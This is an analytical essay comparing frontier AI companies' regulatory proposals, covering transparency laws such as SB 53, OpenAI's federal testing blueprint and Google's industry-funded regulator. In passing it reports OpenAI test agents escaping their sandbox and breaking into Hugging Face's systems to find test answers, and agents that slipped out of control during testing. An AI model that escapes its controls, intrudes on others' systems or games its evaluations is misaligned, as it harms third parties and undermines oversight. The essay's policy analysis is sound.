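The mix of respondents also depends on how a government asks for comments. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries. Individuals made up 36% of respondents in Australia, 74% in another country and 1.4% in the third. A large majority in one of these consultations may simply reflect who heard about it.

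None of these studies examines frontier developers separately. Tran and colleagues, for instance, sorted commenters into six types and put OpenAI in the same category as every other business. Comparing the developers with each other requires reading their submissions.

### Where the developers stood

The table lists each request to the government separately. "Asked for" means the company urged the measure. "Opposed" means it argued against the measure or proposed a voluntary scheme instead. The Meta column is based on accounts in Platformer and PYMNTS.

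| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New binding safety duties on developers | Opposed | Opposed | Asked for, if evidence of critical risk emerges | Opposed for open models |
| Federal testing | Asked for, voluntary | Asked for, voluntary | Asked for, possibly mandatory later | Not reported |
| Federal law in place of state law | Asked for | Asked for | Absent | Criticised state rules |
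| Protection of models from theft and attack | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for, in most detail | Not reported |
| Freedom to publish open-weight models | Asked for, with limits | Absent | Unclear | Asked for |

PYMNTS summarised Microsoft's and Amazon's submissions in four points each, none of which fits these rows. Amazon wanted energy, training for workers, international standards and more AI in government. Microsoft wanted a better electricity grid, access to public data, training, and laws against deepfake fraud, which would apply more to fraudsters than to developers. Either company may have said more in its full submission.

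Two of the codings are open to dispute. One is OpenAI's in the first row, which counts only safety duties. OpenAI did ask for one binding duty of another kind, a requirement that AI companies provide computing power to public universities. Under a looser codebook, OpenAI would have been recorded as asking for new obligations.

Coders could also disagree about Anthropic's position on open-weight models. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights". Such restrictions would in effect prevent companies from publishing those weights online, so one coder might mark Anthropic as opposed to open publication. Another might mark the subject as absent, because Anthropic did not discuss whether American companies should be able to publish their models.

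A company's silence on an issue is even harder to interpret. The government asked for priorities, so a company could leave out something it supported but thought less urgent. It could also leave a technical subject to the Frontier Model Forum, or avoid a request that the administration was sure to reject. Any of these reasons could explain Microsoft's apparent silence on licences, as could a change of mind.

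OpenAI put preemption first among its proposals, and Google included it in its summary. Anthropic's ten-page submission didn't mention state AI laws. Given the prominence its rivals gave the subject, preemption was probably not a priority for Anthropic. Its endorsement of California's SB 53 later that year supports this reading. But the omission doesn't show that Anthropic opposed preemption, since a company can want a federal standard while supporting a state law in the meantime.

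### Meta and open models

Meta worried most that the government might stop it from giving away powerful models. It called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer, and warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the global standard. It also urged federal agencies to use open models, which it considered more secure and easier to adapt.

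Meta had already argued much of this in 2024. In a reply to an earlier US consultation, it said that open models let developers build things that would otherwise cost too much, and that governments saw them as a way to improve public services (Meta, 2024). In November 2024, Meta made its Llama models available to US defence and security agencies, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, added the national security argument in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024).

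The argument's weakness is that a developer can't choose who downloads an open model. Platformer noted that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta's submission did not mention. An American open model may well spread American technology, but it also gives that technology to rivals. Whether releasing it is still worthwhile depends on how far ahead it is of rivals' models. If China already has an equally good open model, withholding the American one achieves little.

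Meta has since become less open itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta would keep some of its largest new models proprietary, and its flagship model, Muse Spark, was released as a closed model. Its requests to governments have changed much less, and it still benefits from the freedom to publish the models it chooses to open. In July, The Next Web (2026) placed Meta with Microsoft, Nvidia and Musk in support of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic wanted tighter controls on the most capable systems. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that in August, as Meta released Muse Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for removing hurdles for American open models.

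Meta has also been slower to accept government testing. The San Juan Daily Star's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* reports that the Trump administration privately urged the company to submit its models for voluntary review.

### How Anthropic differed

Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and therefore proposed a larger role for the government. If there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, it said, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". In its view, the government first needed the staff, computers and tests to gather that evidence. Anthropic had proposed the same order in 2023, with good tests before binding rules.

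Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. In Anthropic's early tests, DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 itself a direct danger to national security, but it wanted the government to be able to check R1's successors quickly.

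Anthropic's proposed duty was modest. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, and it required developers to test their models without requiring the models to pass. Still, OpenAI and Google did not propose mandatory testing under any conditions. Anthropic also wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute while the administration was cutting its staff.

The companies also disagreed about export controls on AI chips. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers, with looser limits for the most trusted. OpenAI wanted to put more countries in the top tier, and Google thought the rule placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell to China under the existing limits, and to reduce the number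 of chips that middle-tier countries could order without review.

Anthropic devoted a chapter to protecting models from theft. Someone who steals a trained model gets the benefit of all the chips used to train it, so a single theft could undo years of export controls. Anthropic asked NIST to write security standards for the data centres that train and run AI models, and wanted intelligence agencies to share warnings with developers. Procurement rules would require companies that sell AI to the government to meet higher standards.

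In March, Anthropic wanted the government to encourage companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models until they reached a common standard of disclosure, but it did not yet ask for a law requiring them to do so. After the White House published its plan in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but called for transparency standards as a next step.

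## Mandatory publication of safety practices: Anthropic's proposal of 2025

In July 2025 Anthropic asked for a law, going beyond the voluntary disclosure it had suggested in March. The law would require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they had. The government would not decide whether the plan was good enough. Anthropic called this "targeted transparency" because it would apply only to the largest developers and their most capable models. The proposal was much milder than the licensing proposals of 2023, but it would bind companies, unlike the voluntary schemes that OpenAI and Google had just proposed.

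### The starting point in October 2024

The idea goes back to Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because models were improving quickly. In one year, the best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49%.

Anthropic offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, as a prototype for the law. The policy requires Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place if a model becomes capable enough to pose a given danger, and adds no delay for less capable models. Other developers had similar policies, but outsiders had no way to verify that a company was following its own.

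Anthropic proposed a law that would make companies publish these policies, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and provide a way to check that the published statements were accurate. The law would also have to give companies a reason to write good policies, since Anthropic conceded that companies "could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Anthropic suggested that regulators could name the threats every policy must address, set standards for the policies, or compare them and hold companies to account for the worst, but it did not choose among these options. It preferred a federal law, but thought states should act if Congress was too slow.

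### The text of July 2025

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is two pages long and reads like an outline for a bill. It exempts start-ups and other small companies, using thresholds that include revenue and research spending.

The proposal would mainly require companies to write and follow a "secure development framework", Anthropic's name at the time for a safety framework. The document must identify the models it covers and describe how the company will test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. It must also explain how the company can change the framework, name an officer responsible for it, and describe how employees can raise concerns. Before releasing a model, the company must separately confirm that it has implemented the framework. The company must keep old versions of the framework for at least five years, which would let an investigator compare what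 it promised at different times.

The proposal defines catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The definition probably excludes cyberattacks in which a model follows a criminal's instructions, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. Anthropic had written at length about cyberattacks in 2024, and it added them to its list of risks in 2026.

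Companies must post the framework on a public website and certify that they are complying with it. They may remove trade secrets, other confidential business information, and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, but must briefly identify and justify each omission. The confidentiality exception is broad, and the proposal does not provide for an official to review the full version and judge whether a company has removed too much.

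Developers must publish a system card with each new model and each substantial new capability in an existing one. The card summarises the tests, their results and the safeguards that the framework required. Since the duty begins at release, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without publishing anything about it. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring confidential reports to the state on risks from internal use.

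The enforcement clauses would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct a violation. This period is reasonable for a missing document but does little about a model already on sale without the tests its developer promised.

The ban on false statements is also meant to protect whistleblowers, as Anthropic explained in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the post that accompanied the text. Whistleblower laws often protect employees who report a violation of the law. If a company skips a test it promised only in a voluntary policy, it may not have broken any law, so an engineer who reports it may have no protection. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company would have to certify that it had followed its framework. If it had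 skipped the test, that certification would be false and therefore illegal, so the engineer would be reporting a violation of the law.

This would not help an employee who believed the company was faithfully following a dangerous plan. By December 2025, Anthropic also wanted the law to ban punishing employees who raised concerns about violations, but an employee would still need a violation to report. SB 53 goes further by protecting safety staff who report serious dangers.

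The July proposal does not require companies to report accidents. It also replaces the check on accuracy that Anthropic wanted in 2024 with a company's own certificate, backed by penalties for lying.

### Why disclosure came before standards

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew what a good safety standard would look like. Agreement on standards and test methods could take "months to years", and existing methods went out of date within months. A law that required companies to describe their tests would still work after the tests changed, while one that prescribed particular tests might soon force companies to spend money on useless ones.

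Anthropic's proposal would require little extra work from developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already had safety policies similar to Anthropic's, and leading developers already published system cards. Anthropic wanted a law so that companies could not withdraw these disclosures later. The published documents would also help legislators decide whether stricter rules were necessary.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further reason in hindsight. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He also admitted that transparency and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible" politically. His view of the politics seems right. Axios described the proposal as light-touch at a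 time when the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that modest bills modelled on industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed.

Still, outdated tests are not a reason to oppose outside review. Anthropic's own 2024 list included flexible ways to judge a company's plan, and the new Illinois law does not prescribe any test for its audits.

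### The problem of the weak plan

The proposal sets no required level of safety. A developer could probably comply by publishing a framework under which it tests each model for an afternoon and then releases it whatever the result, as long as it filled in the other required headings and followed the framework exactly. SB 53 has the same problem because it doesn't set a level of safety either.

Penalties for breaking a plan may make plans worse, because a company can reduce its risk of being penalized by promising less or by wording its promises vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53.

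The 2025 proposal addresses this in two ways. First, it lists minimum contents, which at least stops a company from ignoring biological weapons or a loss of control altogether. Second, it relies on publicity. Anthropic expected disclosure to let the public and policymakers tell responsible companies from irresponsible ones, and there is some support for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public assessments, especially if their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

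Publicity works only if someone reads the documents closely and the company cares about the reaction. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 as strong on the volume of disclosure, but found no mechanism to ensure that anyone understood the disclosures and no dedicated regulator.

### What disclosures under SB 53 have shown

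SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is similar enough to Anthropic's proposal to serve as a test of it. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

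*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether companies keep their promises over time. It compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the 306 changes that affected what an existing commitment required of the company, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document.

Zhu then asked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Revisions with a published account contained 392 changes, including new commitments. Companies omitted 118 of these entirely and, for another 134, named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction, leaving 64% of the changes unidentified. They failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments but only 52% of the strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced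 a threshold for AI research that doubled the pace of 2020–2024 with one for research "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

SB 53 requires companies to justify a material change, but the justification need not list each altered commitment. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. The difference means little with so few revisions, but there is no sign of improvement. The comparison is also an imperfect test of the law because the largest of the later revisions was to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not to its legal compliance framework. The later figure is still 67% without that revision.

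Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding for the study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Other Claude models often gave different answers on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but they consistently classified most changes as weakenings. The study depended on published frameworks, which is a point in favour of disclosure. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

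A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to hold a company to its own commitments. OpenAI had released a coding model that it treated as posing a "High" cybersecurity risk, the first time it had done so for any model. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described this classification as a precaution. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without them.

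*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Disclosure let outsiders spot a possible breach within days, but OpenAI had written the rule itself and explained its meaning when it released the model.

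California's SB 53 was less useful in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law's narrow definition of an incident excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would not have required a report either.

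Even when a company reports an incident, the report goes to the state, and the California Legislature exempted such reports from the public records law, so the public cannot count them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Much of what California has since learned came from an investigation. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and broke its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's caption cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the allegations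 are true, lying about safety can be illegal under these much older laws, and the more serious gap is in what companies must disclose.

### Anthropic's change of position in June 2026

In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic stopped treating disclosure as the main policy tool. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a statement with the same title as Amodei's essay, that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its main reason was that models had become more dangerous. That year its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. He argued that the dangers were now clear enough for a law to target them.

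Neither text gave shortcomings in SB 53, which had been in force for only five months, as a reason for the change. Amodei presented it as the next step in a plan, which is mostly accurate, since Anthropic had called its 2025 proposal an interim measure. The new framework keeps the published safety plans, system cards and ban on false statements, and adds outside evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models.

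It gives a second reason, which has less to do with new capabilities. "Self-assessment is not enough," Anthropic (2026) wrote, while acknowledging that a mature field of independent evaluators did not yet exist. In 2025 Anthropic had asked only for disclosure because testing was immature. By 2026 it had come to think that waiting for testing to mature was the greater risk.

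## Mandatory federal testing without a veto: OpenAI's blueprint of 2026

On 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic called for more than transparency, OpenAI asked Congress to make federal testing compulsory for the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that CAISI, the government's testing institute, examine each of these models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. A White House executive order from the same week relied on voluntary review, so OpenAI was asking for more than the administration was, and for much more than OpenAI had wanted in March 2025.

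OpenAI argued that elected governments, not "any one lab, company, or special interest group", should decide how fast AI advances. Governments need to know what the models can do to decide this well, so much of the plan concerns getting them reliable information. The rest would turn state rules into national law and prepare the country for attacks that use AI, for example by investing in biodefence and cybersecurity.

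Under reverse federalism, states work out common rules first, as California, New York and Illinois have done, and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. Once in place, the federal framework would displace state laws on the same risks, but states could still regulate subjects such as youth protection and electricity. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over SB 53, thought the approach sounded "kinda like normal federalism", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

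### The duties on developers

Developers would first have to evaluate their models for severe risks. OpenAI lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims that conflict with what people intended) and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of more capable ones. Developers would then apply safeguards and explain why the remaining risks were "appropriately managed". OpenAI does not name a level of risk at which developers would have to hold a model back. It wants the assessment to reflect how people will use the model, which makes sense, since a model that only a hundred vetted biologists can use is less dangerous than the same model open to everyone.

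The second duty is to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, much as SB 53 already requires. Companies would also have to describe how they track progress toward recursive self-improvement. They could remove trade secrets, proprietary information and details that would weaken security.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised this exception in a provision-by-provision markup of the blueprint published on 18 June. The same company would write the framework, report on it and choose what to withhold, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan suggested that companies also file a full, confidential version with a regulator, which could check whether the public one was complete. Khan still thought Congress could set up disclosure faster than the rest of the plan, because templates already exist.

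Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed the safety rules and its own framework, and review its internal controls and governance. This procedural audit resembles the one in Illinois. OpenAI wants common standards so that audits work across jurisdictions. Khan raised the familiar problem that the company would be paying its own auditor, and doubted that enough qualified auditors exist.

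The reporting duty OpenAI proposed in June covers critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems a month later were still in testing, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the attack under its own proposal.

Khan also expected a long argument over what counts as a critical incident. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's phrase "dangerous model behavior" could be at least as hard to define.

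OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders, but it does not propose a standard for how strong the protection must be. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to describe its protections and keep to that description.

Finally, the law would protect employees from retaliation if they raised credible concerns with their managers, a regulator or another suitable authority. This protection is broader than in Anthropic's 2025 proposal because it would cover an employee who reported a severe risk even if the company had broken no rule. However, OpenAI does not define "severe risk", and Khan warned that an employee might struggle to win a retaliation case that depended on the term.

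OpenAI leaves the penalties to Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the blueprint "highly reasonable" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. But he thought that million-dollar fines would achieve little and that the government needed a way to force companies to comply.

### The evaluation before release

Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Compulsory testing would begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but OpenAI gives no date and does not say who would decide that CAISI was ready.

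CAISI would then test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and judge the risk of the system the public would use. Only the most capable models would need this evaluation. Because developers often release updates, the law would set thresholds for when a new version needs another one. Companies could let other outside parties test the model before or during CAISI's review.

CAISI could recommend mitigations, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because of a shortage of staff or equipment, or some other constraint, the developer could release the model without penalty.

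OpenAI does not propose a number of days. If Congress set a limit of 30 days, for example, and a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the deadline would be 31 March.

- **CAISI finishes with a bad finding.** On 25 March it reports that its testers easily got past the safeguards and obtained serious help with a biological weapon. It recommends stronger safeguards. The developer could spend April adding them, or release the model unchanged on 26 March. It would have to publish the finding and its response, and it could still face liability if severe harm followed.
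- **CAISI does not finish.** Its biologists are busy with two other models, and 31 March passes without a result. The developer can release the model on 1 April. Nobody outside the company may know about the weak safeguards, and there is no finding to publish.

The public would therefore know less about a dangerous model if CAISI was short of staff. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI would have to complete the evaluation after release. It also does not say when the 30 days start, so a company could use up much of that time by being slow to give CAISI full access.

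Khan proposed a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. If the extension were 15 days, CAISI would have until 15 April. Without a firm deadline, an underfunded institute could delay a model indefinitely and turn testing into a licensing requirement. A single short extension would keep most of the protection against this and delay the developer by only two weeks.

OpenAI's main argument against a veto was that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". It also valued iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model, learns from how people use it and improves it in small steps. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quoted, liked the choice of a civilian institute because he thought that testing mostly without classified material would keep the scheme from becoming a licensing system. But OpenAI also asked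 for CAISI to have classified computers, so some of the work would probably be secret.

Khan thought that without a veto, "mandatory" testing was closer to advisory, and compared CAISI's role to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan considered this workable for most risks, because bad publicity and the threat of liability give companies a reason to fix problems, but neither can undo a catastrophe.

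Mowshowitz was less worried because he expected that, if the results were alarming enough, national security officials would step in whether or not a law authorised them, and the major developers would cooperate. He may be right, but such an informal veto would have no published criteria, deadline or right of appeal. A company could have less protection than under a statute that openly allowed the government to block a model.

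Most developers would presumably act on a warning that their model could help someone build a weapon, so a veto would change little for them. A veto would matter when a company disagrees with the warning, or fears falling behind a rival, and decides to go ahead. OpenAI's plan relies on such cases being rare or on public pressure being strong enough to prevent them.

### Assessments of recursive self-improvement

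An evaluation just before release would come too late to show how a developer had already used the model internally, for example to build the next one. OpenAI therefore proposed separate, regular assessments for developers above a set level of capability, whether or not they were about to release anything.

The process would have four steps:

1. CAISI would develop ways to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, together with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners.
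2. Developers would share their own measurements with CAISI.
3. An outside organisation that CAISI had certified would check those measurements using CAISI's methods. It would also look at the most capable models in internal use, the company's security and how it monitors its models.
4. CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up and whether further action was necessary.

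These assessments would examine technical progress, while the annual audit would check whether a company had followed its rules. OpenAI does not say how often the assessments would take place or who would pay for them. The findings would go to CAISI, and the blueprint does not require anyone to publish them.

There is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's use of the term has shifted. In June it described AI that speeds up AI development as an early sign of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. In September Lehane wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of OpenAI's research, but that this "is not recursive self-improvement". The two statements are consistent if the first refers to an early stage and the second to full recursive self-improvement. A law requiring companies to report their progress would still need to define where that progress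 begins.

Khan thought companies could have the most lasting influence through this measurement. Whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, and developers would help design it and supply the data. Khan did not want to exclude developers, because CAISI needs their knowledge. But Khan wanted CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

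Khan also questioned using private assessors. Governments tend to rely on them when there is too much work for officials, as with the security checks on cloud services sold to federal agencies. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself. That might be quicker than creating a new industry, and it would avoid assessors who depend on the companies for their income. OpenAI wanted CAISI to support new assessment organisations with grants, which would ease the shortage of assessors but not their conflict of interest.

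### The order of construction

Khan's broadest objection was that OpenAI listed obligations without making clear which had to come first. Congress can displace state law with one sentence in a statute, but CAISI may need years to develop tests and certify assessors. If Congress did so before CAISI was ready, state rules would disappear while the federal system was not yet working.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this. It wanted CAISI to build its expertise first and take on new duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. It also placed preemption last, "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". There would be no gap if "in place" means that the framework is working, but there could be a long one if it means only that Congress has passed the law.

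The gap would also be smaller than Khan's warning suggests. SB 53 has no equivalent of the tests and assessments that need years of work, so displacing it would not remove them. Congress could almost immediately copy its duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. Enforcement is harder to replace, because California's attorney general can already seek penalties and OpenAI did not name a federal agency that would do the same. Mowshowitz thought there was "a real possibility" that Congress would pass a good law and officials would then not enforce it.

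The lack of agreed test methods is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. Khan noted that there are no agreed methods even for cyber and biological risks. But developers and CAISI already test models for some of these dangers, and the tests still have some value even though their results are harder to compare. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement are harder to measure, and a duty to test for either would be largely symbolic until the methods improve.

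Congress could deal with much of this by keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule is operating. It would also need to set a date for the mandatory evaluations, because the phased approach could otherwise postpone them indefinitely.

### What changed by September

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began asking for rules on models still in development. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, becoming the first major developer to seek changes to that law, The Next Web reported. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, so legislators had little time to act on it.

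OpenAI had also become more worried about an upcoming model, Astra. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged that Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security, and said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

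Lehane's statement of 9 September called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, with duties that depend on what a model can do. This was less important than the other changes because it mostly restated the June blueprint, which had already proposed compulsory testing for the most capable models.

| Subject | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Report those involving deployed models | Also notify an organisation promptly if a model in development breaks into its systems |
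| Monitoring | Outside assessors review a developer's internal monitoring | Developers must monitor for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work |
| Pace of development | CAISI informs decisions about pace | Governments set shared standards for when development should slow or stop |
| State law | Build on three state laws | Support four more California bills as well |
| Timing | Phased, with no date | Congress should act before it adjourns |

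The new notice requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but would have required OpenAI to tell only the victim. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents that should cover.

Some coverage made the request sound stricter than it was. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among the requirements OpenAI wanted. Lehane had described such a test only as a step OpenAI itself had introduced for Astra before wider use within the company. He presented the June blueprint as the path to a federal law and did not revise the blueprint's position that CAISI should have no veto.

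The call for standards on slowing or stopping development went furthest beyond the June text. Lehane wanted governments to agree on safety standards, and wrote that if a developer could meet them only by slowing down, safety should come first. According to The Next Web, he had also told the Guardian in August that a national law should include a pause mechanism. But the September statement does not propose giving any official the power to order a pause. OpenAI promised to slow or stop its own work when it could not make a system safe enough, but the company itself would decide when that was the case.

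Lehane also wanted developers to start on voluntary standards without waiting for governments. Competition authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. In June OpenAI had asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could work together on safety, and Khan read this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Khan supported narrow protection for sharing information about threats, but warned that companies could use broader protection to coordinate releases and make it harder for new competitors to enter.

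The four California bills had narrower aims. SB 813 sets up a scheme for independent assessment that the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes as voluntary (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. SB 1119 concerns children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would make gene synthesis companies follow federal screening standards.

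Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI announced its support for them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so the endorsement probably made little difference to either bill. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had opposed both because it feared California would create a separate system of AI standards.

Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He pointed to Astra, to early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and to an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He did not say which bills OpenAI had reconsidered. His reason fits the bills on outside assessment and biological threats better than the one on children's chatbots, which would have been useful even without more capable models. The attack on Hugging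 Face seems at least as important a reason for the new rules on models in development.

Within a week OpenAI had moved from stating general principles to supporting part of a federal bill. The FRONTIER Act, which House members from both parties introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 15 September Lehane endorsed the bill's requirement for outside assessment, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called the company's first support for such a federal mandate. OpenAI had asked for one in June, but without bill text it could be held to.

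OpenAI supported only parts of the act, and agreement among developers was limited. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. Two days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the talks, fearing that the result would let the industry police itself.

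## An industry-funded regulator under federal oversight: Google's proposal of 2026

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on 25 June 2026, proposed that frontier developers fund a private regulator of their own industry, supervised by a federal agency. Google called it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Less than three weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body under his own name in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Both plans use the regulator of American stockbrokers as a model. But Hassabis wants frontier models eventually to have to pass a test before release, a requirement that Google's paper does not propose.

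Proposing the FARO was a considerable change for Google, which had opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023 and in 2025 had wanted federal testing to stay voluntary. Google still prefers to apply existing laws, amended where necessary, to everyday AI such as chatbots and to questions such as copyright.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The SEC "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

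Brokerage firms pay for FINRA through fees, and nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. A firm that dislikes a decision can't stop paying or switch to a more lenient regulator. FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, points out that board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

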